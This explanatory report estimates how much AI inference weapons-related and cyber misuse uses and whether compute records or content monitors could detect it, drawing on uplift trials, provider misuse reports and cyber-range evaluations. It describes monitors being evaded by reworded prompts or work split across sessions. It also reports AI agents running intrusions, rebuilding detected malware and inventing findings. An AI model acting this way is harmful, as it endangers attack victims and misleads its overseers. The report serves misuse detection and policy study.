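# How much AI inference serious misuse needs, and whether it shows in compute data

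## What is inference volume, and who can measure it?

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. It happens when a chatbot answers a question, or when a company uses a model to sort a million invoices overnight. Training is the separate, earlier process of creating the model, and for a leading model it takes one enormous computation in a few data centers. Inference consists of billions of small computations every day, for customers all over the world.

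Anyone who misuses a finished model does it through inference. A person who wants advice relevant to a weapon might need a handful of conversations, while a group that uses AI to break into computer networks might keep it running for weeks. Both can be high-consequence misuse, meaning deliberate use of AI that could cause mass casualties, major disruption or harm to very many people. If the dangerous uses needed unusual amounts of inference, a company or a government could look for them in records of how much computing each customer uses, without reading anyone's conversations. Whether that can work depends mostly on how much inference the harmful uses take compared with other uses.

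### Tokens, requests and agents

A model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page is nearly 700 tokens. Providers count both input and output tokens. Input tokens include the user's question and whatever the software sends with it, such as standing instructions, files and earlier messages in the conversation. Output tokens are what the model writes, including the long working notes that "reasoning" models produce before they answer, which the user may never see. A request, or exchange, is one call to a model and the model's reply.

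Requests vary enormously in size. Some of the best public figures come from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models from dozens of labs through a single API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests over the twelve months to November 2026, an average of about 15,000 tokens per request. Few requests are close to that average. OpenRouter classifies API keys, the credentials customers' software uses to send requests, as human or agentic based on how they are used. In October 2026, the average request carried about 3,500 tokens for human keys and 86,200 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, for agentic keys.

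In agentic use, a model works through many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and calls itself repeatedly with little human input. The requests are so long because the model keeps no memory between calls, and the agent's software has to resend the instructions, files and results so far at every step. If an agent added 1,500 tokens of new material at each step and ran for 112 steps, the number of turns in OpenRouter's average agentic conversation, its first request would hold 1,500 tokens and its last 168,000. The average would be about 85,000, close to what OpenRouter measured. The requests would total 9.5 million tokens, of which only 168,000, under 2%, would be new, and the rest would be material resent from earlier steps.

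Providers avoid most of the repeated work by storing the results of the first reading. Input tokens stored this way are called cached tokens, and reading them again takes much less compute. They still count as tokens, which makes it hard to estimate computing power from token counts.

OpenRouter's two averages can also be used to convert requests to tokens. Where an account of misuse gives the number of requests but not the number of tokens, 3,500 and 86,200 tokens per request are reasonable low and high guesses, so a thousand requests would be between 3.5 million and 86 million tokens. The high factor probably overstates the tokens in a case from 2025, because the average agentic request was 11 times as long as the average human one in December 2025 and 24 times as long by October.

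### Four views of the same activity

Suppose the 112-step agent runs overnight on a rented model. Several parties hold some record of it, and they see quite different things.

The model provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, can add up the tokens used by all its customers. Such totals are aggregate compute data, meaning tokens, chip-hours or power summed over many customers, without their content. Outsiders often get only these totals, usually from a chief executive on an earnings call. The agent's night of work adds 9.5 million tokens to a daily total in the tens of trillions.

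The same provider keeps records for each account, at least for billing. Account-level data covers the volume, timing and payments of one customer, again without the content of the requests, but it can still reveal patterns of use. In OpenRouter's October data, the median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human keys, and agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests, against 1% for human keys. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, drew findings on regional demand, price sensitivity and customer loyalty mainly from such metadata. Resellers can keep a lab from seeing who is using its model, because the lab may see OpenRouter's thousands of customers as a single very large account.

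A toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same number of requests at the same hours and pay with the same kind of card, in which case only the text of their requests distinguishes them. A model provider can usually see that text because its own chips process it, but it doesn't have to keep it. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a record of OpenAI's developer conference by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that in September 2026 the company announced Private Intelligence, a service that can run safety checks without storing content. Under such an arrangement, automatic checks would still work at the moment of use, but an investigator who became suspicious a month later would have no stored text to examine.

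The company that can read a request is often not the lab that built the model. Open-weight models, which their makers publish for anyone to run, handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, and 131 companies served models through the platform over the year. A user with enough chips can also run an open-weight model alone, in which case no provider sees the text.

That user probably rents the chips from a cloud provider. The provider usually knows which customer has the chips, how many there are, how heavily they are used and how much power they draw. It usually doesn't know what they compute, but it can attempt workload classification, which means inferring the kind of job, such as training or inference, from outside measurements. The overnight agent would be hard to find this way, even in principle, if it ran on a shared service, because one chip typically handles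 requests from many people at once. Some companies occupy several of these positions. Google makes models, serves them to customers and rents out chips, though different people inside Google may hold each kind of record.

### How much inference is ordinary?

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the company's model APIs were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in July 2026. Citing Alphabet's third-quarter results, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the rate had reached nearly 32 billion by October, up from 7 billion a year earlier. These rates come to about 32 trillion tokens a day in July and 46 trillion in October. They exclude Search and the Gemini app, because Google (2025) defined the measure as "direct API use by our customers" when it reported the 7 billion figure.

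OpenRouter, a reseller, processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, or 36 trillion a day, which is close to the volume of Google's own API business. Agentic keys sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of the requests.

Real totals change every quarter, so it helps to compare against a fixed one. The reference provider is an imagined company that processes 40 trillion tokens a day, a round figure between OpenRouter's 36 trillion and Google's 46 trillion. That is about 460 million tokens a second. Its daily volume would be enough for 11 billion requests of the average human size, or 460 million of the average agentic size. The 112-step agent's whole night of work is about one part in 4 million of that daily volume.

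An account that uses billions of tokens a day is large, but hundreds of lawful customers use that much. By Pichai's count, nearly 500 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the year to July 2026, and more than 2,000 enterprises passed 100 billion. A trillion a year is about 2.7 billion a day, or 0.007% of the reference provider's volume. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, a speech to developers in May, put the use of "top companies" at about a trillion tokens a day. One company using that much would account for 2.5% of the reference provider's volume. Google's own staff were then using more than 3 trillion a day in their AI programming tools, up from half a trillion in March.

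### From tokens to computing

Regulators and cloud companies tend to think in chips and arithmetic, so it helps to be able to convert. The standard unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training has set, and to process one token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and the ones in use are the active parameters. This gives a simple rule:

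FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Running a billion tokens through a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 2 × 10²⁰, FLOP. A chip that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 670,000 seconds, or nearly 8 days, to do this. That speed is a little under a third of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip of the last few years. At the same speed, an average human request takes a chip a little over 2 seconds, and an average agentic request takes nearly a minute.

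These inputs are all assumptions and could easily be off several-fold. Companies with closed models rarely publish how many active parameters their models have, and a model with 20 billion would need a fifth as much computing for the same tokens. The rule also leaves out the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text and is no longer small at 86,200 tokens. The rule is still accurate enough for estimating orders of magnitude.

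Caching changes the answer more than any of this. In OpenRouter's October data, 99% of agentic tokens were input, so a billion agentic tokens contain about 990 million of input and 10 million of output. If the provider has 90% of the input in its cache, it has to process only 99 million tokens of fresh input and 10 million of output, or 109 million in all. The compute needed drops from about 8 chip-days to 0.8. The cached share could reach 98% in the idealized 112-step job, but 90% is more cautious because stored results expire and agents trim or rewrite their history.

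That estimate slightly overstates the savings from caching, because the provider has to hold the saved results in memory and the model still reads them for every new token it writes. OpenRouter's prices give some idea of how large the correction should be. On average, a fresh input token costs the customer nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. If those prices track the provider's real costs, which they do only loosely, the same billion tokens are equivalent to about 245 million fresh input tokens, or just under 2 chip-days. One to two chip-days per billion tokens therefore seems a fair estimate for an agent on a model of this size.

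Token counts therefore overstate the computing behind agentic use, by roughly four to nine times on these assumptions. With no caching, the reference provider would need about 310,000 chips running around the clock. If all its traffic were as heavily cached as the agent's, it would need about 34,000, or about 76,000 if estimated from prices. All three fleets are consistent with 40 trillion tokens a day, so neither the token count nor the chip count is enough to estimate the other closely.

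### Why companies' totals are hard to compare

The biggest difficulty is deciding which tokens to count. In a May 2026 speech, Pichai gave two totals for Google. The model APIs processed roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, and all of the company's products together processed over 3.2 quadrillion a month. That is about 27 trillion a day for the APIs and 107 trillion for all products, nearly a fourfold difference. Any customer's share is therefore smaller when measured against the wider total. The reference provider is based on the narrower one, which suits a company selling access to its models, but a misuser who works through a consumer app would be counted in the wider total.

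Differences in scope are also the main difficulty in comparing countries. China's daily total passed 500 trillion tokens in June 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) says this figure measures "aggregate model processing activity", not the number of users or models. An essay on a Chinese business site, 虎嗅网's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), compares that total with 180 trillion a day for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and 22 trillion for OpenAI's API as of April. On these figures, ByteDance handles about eight times as many tokens as OpenAI's API, yet the essay puts ByteDance's yearly revenue from models at about $4 billion and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. Its most plausible explanation, which nobody outside ByteDance can check, is that the company counts tokens about as broadly as Google does, in which case its total should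 be compared with Google's 107 trillion.

| Whose tokens | What the count covers | Date (2026) | Trillion tokens a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API | April | 22 | 虎嗅网 |
| Google | API | May | 27 | Pichai |
| Google | API | July | 32 | Pichai |
| OpenRouter | All requests | November | 36 | OpenRouter |
| Google | API | October | 46 | Rijo |
| Google | All products | May | 107 | Pichai |
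| ByteDance | Unclear | By August | 180 | 虎嗅网 |
| China | Unclear, probably wide | June | over 500 | TechNode |

Even with the same scope, the amount of text in a token varies. Each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and developers change them. Anthropic's tokenizer for Claude 4.7 and later models produces about 30% more tokens from the same text, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis written for investors. A customer's token count would therefore rise by about 30% if they moved to the newer models and changed nothing else.

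A token also doesn't represent a fixed amount of use. When Google's monthly total stood at 1.3 quadrillion, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued that the number mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor guide to how much people used the products. It named reasoning models as the main driver. One version of Gemini Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, and even a greeting could trigger dozens of hidden steps. Video, images and audio probably added to the count as well, though Google gave no breakdown. The article seems right about use, but the total is also a poor measure of computing effort, because a cached token and a newly generated one count equally even though their prices differ by a factor of 28. Pichai's 2026 figures do not separate the two.

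Finally, the totals overlap. A request sent through OpenRouter to a Google model is part of OpenRouter's 36 trillion a day and very likely part of Google's 46 trillion too, so adding the two figures probably counts it twice.

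## How few queries can weapons-related misuse need?

If a few good answers from a chatbot could get someone past the hardest step in making a weapon, the misuse would not show up in counts of tokens or chip-hours. Ten average human requests total 35,000 tokens, which the reference provider processes in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

People disagree about whether misuse would work like that. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2 by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assumes in its main argument that a small team of would-be bioterrorists, none of them top experts, would need the equivalent of many hours of advice. That probably means at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. A footnote considers an AI that occasionally produces a really good answer, in which case somewhere between 1 and 30 queries would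 be dangerous. Redwood Research doubts that such answers would help much, but concedes that this may be what people disagree about.

The number of queries depends on the kind of help the person needs. Someone who already has the training, equipment and materials may lack a single fact, or may not know which published paper contains it. Finding it takes between one and a few dozen requests, or about 100,000 tokens at most. A beginner in a laboratory needs help with one failed attempt after another. The requests may run to hundreds or thousands, but they arrive over weeks because there is little new to ask until the last batch has worked or failed. In design and software work, the model produces the work itself by drafting documents or writing and testing code, and an agent can use more tokens in a night than someone typing questions uses in a month.

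So the people who could do the most with ten queries are mostly experts, who already needed the least help. A novice who needs guidance at every step will leave a much longer record of queries.

### What the trials measured

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. Researchers usually measure it by giving one group access to AI models and another group only the internet, and comparing their work. Most trials report how long participants had, which gives a rough limit on how much they could have asked the models.

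In the shortest trials, participants only write a plan. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute found no such trial at the six other AI companies it reviewed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the published studies, lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4.

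The AI company Reflection ran a similar exercise, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or the rival model Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant. At the usual human pace of one request every 47 seconds, five hours allows fewer than 400 requests, or about 1.3 million tokens.

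Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% when they also had LLMs. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be a ratio of odds, while the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. Experts had taken four of the problem sets without AI, and the novices with LLMs outscored them on three.

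In this trial, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.49 from a single prompt, while the assisted novices scored 0.25 even though they could ask as often as they liked. When a question has a definite answer, one well-written prompt can be more useful than hours of conversation.

The other result comes from the one task set on which models gave no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect this removed most of what a model could have added. If so, the most valuable help on that task set would have been pointing to that paper, which takes very few queries. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the participants' instructions were missing a section by mistake and some models refused to answer.

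METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recounts that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living cells. The research group Active Site ran the largest test of this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt non-hazardous tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time, without safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

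That result is weak evidence of no effect, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Two smaller wet-lab trials, with 8 and 10 people, were no more conclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists no evidence of uplift for the first and a trend in favour of AI for the second.

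The models of mid-2025 are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the Active Site transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that wrong advice from the models, as well as any lack of hands-on skill, had held the novices back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

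The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical lab work, and that it may depend on how much the user already knows. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that its models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors, but not that they can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

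In the study by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so someone who attended the average of 37 sessions would have sent about 850. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens per person. The heaviest user's total equals about 16 average agentic requests, or a seventh of what the 112-step agent uses in one night. If all 75 people who used the models had matched that user, the reference provider would process their 105 million tokens in a quarter of a second.

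These counts may leave out the conversation history that the software sends again with each prompt. At 3,500 tokens a request, 850 prompts would be about 3 million tokens, twice the highest total in the trial. Even if the counts were ten times too low, the use would still be tiny. More use also did not predict more success, at least on the one task where the researchers tested this, so a person's token count would have been a poor guide to how much the models were helping.

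### The biological cases

None of the published cases ended in a biological weapon, so none of them shows how many queries one would take. The closest evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which includes five cases of biological research the company found worrying. The work was dual-use, meaning its results could serve medicine or weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

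In one case a researcher studying avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters blocked the riskiest biology on its stronger models, so all of this took place on its weakest ones, and the company judged the help to be limited and mainly clerical. Suppose there were 5,000 messages, each counted as one request of the average human size:

5,000 × 3,500 = 17.5 million tokens

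The reference provider would process 840 trillion tokens in three weeks, so the researcher's share would be about 0.000002%. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, the whole exchange would take one chip a little over three hours. If every message had been as large as an average agentic request, the total would be 431 million tokens and the share 0.00005%. The lower estimate averages about 830,000 tokens a day, and a customer who uses a trillion tokens a year averages more than 3,000 times as much.

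In another, much shorter case, someone had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. The filters did not block it, because the work was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken the virus. This person was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, whose account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

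Anthropic does not give the number of messages in that hour. At one a minute, there would be 60, or 210,000 tokens at the human size and 5.2 million at the agentic size. If the reseller's account carried 30,000 messages in all, the application would be 0.2% of them, so it would be hard to find by volume even within that account.

The two cases involved different tasks, but differences between the models may partly explain the gap between weeks and an hour. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for the user to correct and can draft a whole document at once, so a given piece of work probably takes fewer messages as models improve. Token use may not fall, though, because the model may do more work on each request.

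The other three cases have no message counts. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If each had used 5,000 messages of the human size, all 35 would total about 610 million tokens, which the reference provider processes in 1.3 seconds.

### Software for conventional weapons

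Engineering work uses more queries. The same report describes six conventional weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved designing weapons or writing software for them, and two involved procurement and intelligence gathering. A group in Yemen working on guided rockets ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, one reviewing it and one doing research. An actor in China took a suite of about 16 targeting modules through 12 versions, and another produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages over many drafts.

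Anthropic gives no message counts here, so any figure is a guess. If a small team ran three agents, and each completed one job the size of the 112-step conversation every working day for 13 weeks, they would use about 1.9 billion tokens in total. That is roughly a hundred times the estimate for the influenza researcher, but 0.00005% of the reference provider's volume over the same period. On a working day, the team would use about 1% as much as a customer on a trillion tokens a year. A small software company with a few programmers could easily use as much as the team.

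Some of this work also does not appear in the provider's records. The group in Yemen had built simulation tools that run without Claude, and one of the Chinese actors used Claude alongside a model it ran on an internal network.

### Repeated chances to notice

Redwood's argument does not need the volume to be large. If a project takes many requests, a provider that checks their content gets many chances to notice it, and one success is enough to ban the user and alert the police. If each of n requests has a probability p of being caught, then:

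Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In Redwood Research's example, a catastrophic project takes 100 queries and monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each one, so the chance of catching the user before the project is finished is 99.4%. The table applies the same calculation to the other cases and adds a much weaker monitor.

| Requests | Comparable to | Chance of being caught at 5% per request | At 0.1% per request |
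|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single missing fact | 5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | The top of the low range in Redwood's footnote | 79% | 3% |
| 60 | The grant application, at one message a minute | 95% | 6% |
| 100 | Redwood's example | 99.4% | 10% |
| 850 | An average novice in the Active Site trial | nearly 100% | 57% |
| 5,000 | The influenza researcher, as estimated above | nearly 100% | 99.3% |

The argument looks strong for novices. Participants in the Active Site trial sent hundreds of prompts each and still mostly failed, and if the work had been recognisably dangerous, even a poor monitor would have had a fair chance of catching at least one of those prompts. The drawback is false alarms. In Redwood's example, the monitor can flag 0.1% of innocent queries for a human to read, which would be 11 million a day if the reference provider's traffic consisted of average human requests. The proposal therefore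 confines this monitoring to a separate biology service with identity checks.

The formula also treats each request as an independent chance to catch the user, which overstates the odds of detection. A user who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can use it again, and a check that misses one request in a project will probably miss the next for the same reason. Redwood proposes combining several different checks, so that no single trick defeats them all, and banning people caught experimenting with ways around them.

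The cases give the argument mixed support. The influenza researcher sent thousands of messages, and Anthropic did find the account, but only after several weeks of work. In two other cases, about venoms and toxins, the research went ahead largely unimpeded because the filter was designed to keep novices away from known biological weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds with plausible medical uses. When the content looks legitimate, p is close to zero, and a thousand requests are hardly more likely to lead to detection than one.

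The weapons engineers lowered p differently, by splitting their work across many sessions so that no single session showed its overall purpose. Anthropic makes a similar point about the procurement case, where each request for a quote or a supplier looked mundane. In such cases, a provider gets its repeated chances only if it can connect the sessions, which is much harder when a reseller mixes a dozen customers in one account.

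Weapons-related misuse seems to need more than a handful of queries for novices and for engineering projects, but a handful could well be enough for an expert who lacks one fact. We can't tell from the published cases how common such expert misuse is, because they include only users whom a provider noticed, and a provider would probably not notice someone who asked ten careful questions and left.

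## How much inference does an AI-run cyber campaign use?

In cyber misuse, the model can do most of the work itself, because breaking into a computer consists of reading, writing and running programs. Someone who gets advice about a weapon still has to do the physical work. Inference use therefore varies much more in cyber misuse than in weapons advice, from a few million tokens in total to billions a day.

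The amount of inference an AI-run cyber campaign uses depends mostly on how often the work repeats. Writing one malicious program is an ordinary software job that ends when the program works. Searching software for flaws can go on for as long as someone pays for it, since there is always more code to read. Intrusions use the most inference when a group attacks many organisations at once, because every target has a different network and needs at least one agent of its own.

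### Writing one tool

The most common cyber misuse of AI seems to be developing hacking tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. Anthropic picked accounts whose activity it could describe in detail, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts it banned.

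The study counts techniques and gives no token totals, but four in five of these accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so ordinary programming sessions give some idea of the volume. Dhanani and Kosec (2026), in *Full-Stack Optimizations for Agentic Inference with Dynamo*, traced a Claude Code session of 42 calls that read 891,000 cached tokens and stored 76,000 new ones, or about 23,000 tokens per call. They write that such tools make hundreds of calls in a session, and 300 calls of that size would use 7 million tokens, a little less than the 112-step agent uses in a night. If developing a piece of malware took twenty nights at the agent's rate, it would use 190 million tokens, or 0.0005% of what the reference provider processes in a day.

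A tool can also keep using inference after it is built. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a group that it links to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware and rebuilt any that was detected. The amount of inference this takes depends on how often the malware is detected, and Anthropic doesn't give that number.

The share of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The increase came mostly from people using Claude inside networks they had already entered, though better detection may explain part of it.

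### Searching software for flaws

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, used several of them to look for security flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, using under £150 in tokens. The whole two-week project cost less than £1,000. People's time was the scarcer resource. Having a model read the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most alarming reports, but experienced engineers then had to work out which were real.

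Defenders have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic (2026) reports on a dashboard dated November 2 that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches. An attacker has less to check, because one working flaw may be enough.

Turning a flaw into a working attack takes more inference. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic did this with a known flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers, in under a day and for less than $2,000 of inference. That excludes the cost of finding the flaw. At $2.30 per million tokens, the rate implied by a recent AISI test described below, $2,000 would buy about 870 million tokens, which the reference provider processes in two seconds. The model Anthropic was testing, Claude Mythos Preview, may well have had a different price.

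How much of this spending is wasted depends heavily on the model. In another of Anthropic's tests, models tried to build working exploits from crashes that people had already found in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's protections removed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. At those rates, Opus 4.6 would need an average of 125 attempts for each success, and Mythos Preview would need fewer than two.

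### What simulated attacks cost

The best measurements of whole intrusions come from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. AISI's range The Last Ones has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. Its results were still improving when the budget ran out. AISI later reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

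The Last Ones had deliberate weaknesses and nobody defending it. AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with up-to-date security controls and no planted entry point. On December 1, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) counts 12 such runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

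*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, which works out to $2.30 per million tokens. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The reference provider processes the median run's 73.1 million tokens in about a sixth of a second. If each request used 86,200 tokens, OpenRouter's average for agentic requests, the run would consist of about 850 requests, or roughly one a minute. If each used 23,000 tokens, as in the Claude Code session, the run would send a request every 17 seconds. Both rates are slower than that of the typical agentic key on OpenRouter, which sends a request every 8.5 seconds.

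Real intrusions could use more or less inference than this. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no people responding to alarms, and an attacker has to start again if defenders throw them out. On the other hand, most real networks contain old and neglected systems, which Zero Energy did not have. AISI also thinks that a person steering the agent, or better software around it, could improve the results.

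### What a small budget buys

The relation between tokens and success is fairly regular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds 5.4 points:

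Success rate ≈ 5% + 5.4% × log₂(budget ÷ 2 million)

Dividing the budget by the success rate gives the average number of tokens spent per success, if every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 4 million | 10% | 39 million |
| 16 million | 21% | 76 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Longer attempts succeed more often, but beyond a fairly low token limit per attempt, each success takes more tokens on average. With 500 million tokens, an attacker could make ten attempts of 50 million and expect three successes on average, or make 125 attempts of 4 million and expect about 13. An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into therefore does best by trying many targets and giving up early on each, while one who wants a particular organisation has to make long attempts.

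The averages don't show that some tasks are never solved in short attempts. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, no matter how good it was at the individual skills. The same paper found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let current frontier models reliably do tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, up from about 2. So an attacker with very little money can afford to attack easy targets, but probably not hard ones.

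The cost of inference is a weak protection, because even hard attacks are not expensive. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A median run against Zero Energy cost less than many people pay for a phone. Work that would take an expert weeks needs far more inference. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These figures are very rough, and they rise faster than the curve AISI fitted to its own data. But at the price per token of the Zero Energy runs, a billion tokens would cost $2,300, which would deter a teenager but be a minor expense for a criminal group.

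The attacker could also use a cheaper model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got the least far on the ranges, but it and Opus 4.5 both solved a set of narrower tasks every time, at $0.28 per task for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus. A cheaper model can therefore save money if the work is easy enough. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy suggest that spending more can't always make up for a weaker model. Even where an older model can succeed, it may need more tokens. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that, at equal token prices, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

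### The campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known real case, which the company detected in mid-September. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

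Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go from looking at a network to attacking it. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked through a database for 2 to 6 hours, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude kept track of its progress across sessions spanning several days. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the group had to check its results.

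Anthropic published no token total. The closest figure it gave is that Claude made "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" at the peak. The common claim that it made thousands of requests per second comes from an error in the company's announcement, which Anthropic corrected the next day. Two thousand agentic requests a second, kept up all day, would use about 15 trillion tokens, or 37% of the reference provider's volume, which would be noticeable without special methods.

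For an upper estimate, suppose that the group made three requests a second all day, and that each was as large as OpenRouter's average agentic request:

3 × 86,400 seconds = 259,200 requests a day

259,200 × 86,200 tokens ≈ 22 billion tokens a day

That is about 0.06% of the reference provider's daily volume. It would occupy 22 to 45 chips, at the one to two chip-days per billion tokens estimated earlier for a heavily cached agent.

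Only the request rate, "multiple per second", comes from the campaign itself. Three per second is a reasonable guess, because 30 agents each sending a request every 8.5 seconds would together send about 3.5 a second. The other two inputs are probably too high. The request size dates from October 2026, and at 23,000 tokens per request the total falls to 6 billion tokens a day. The most doubtful assumption is that the peak rate lasted 24 hours. If the peak consisted of 5,000 requests at three a second, it lasted less than half an hour and used about 430 million tokens, even at the larger request size.

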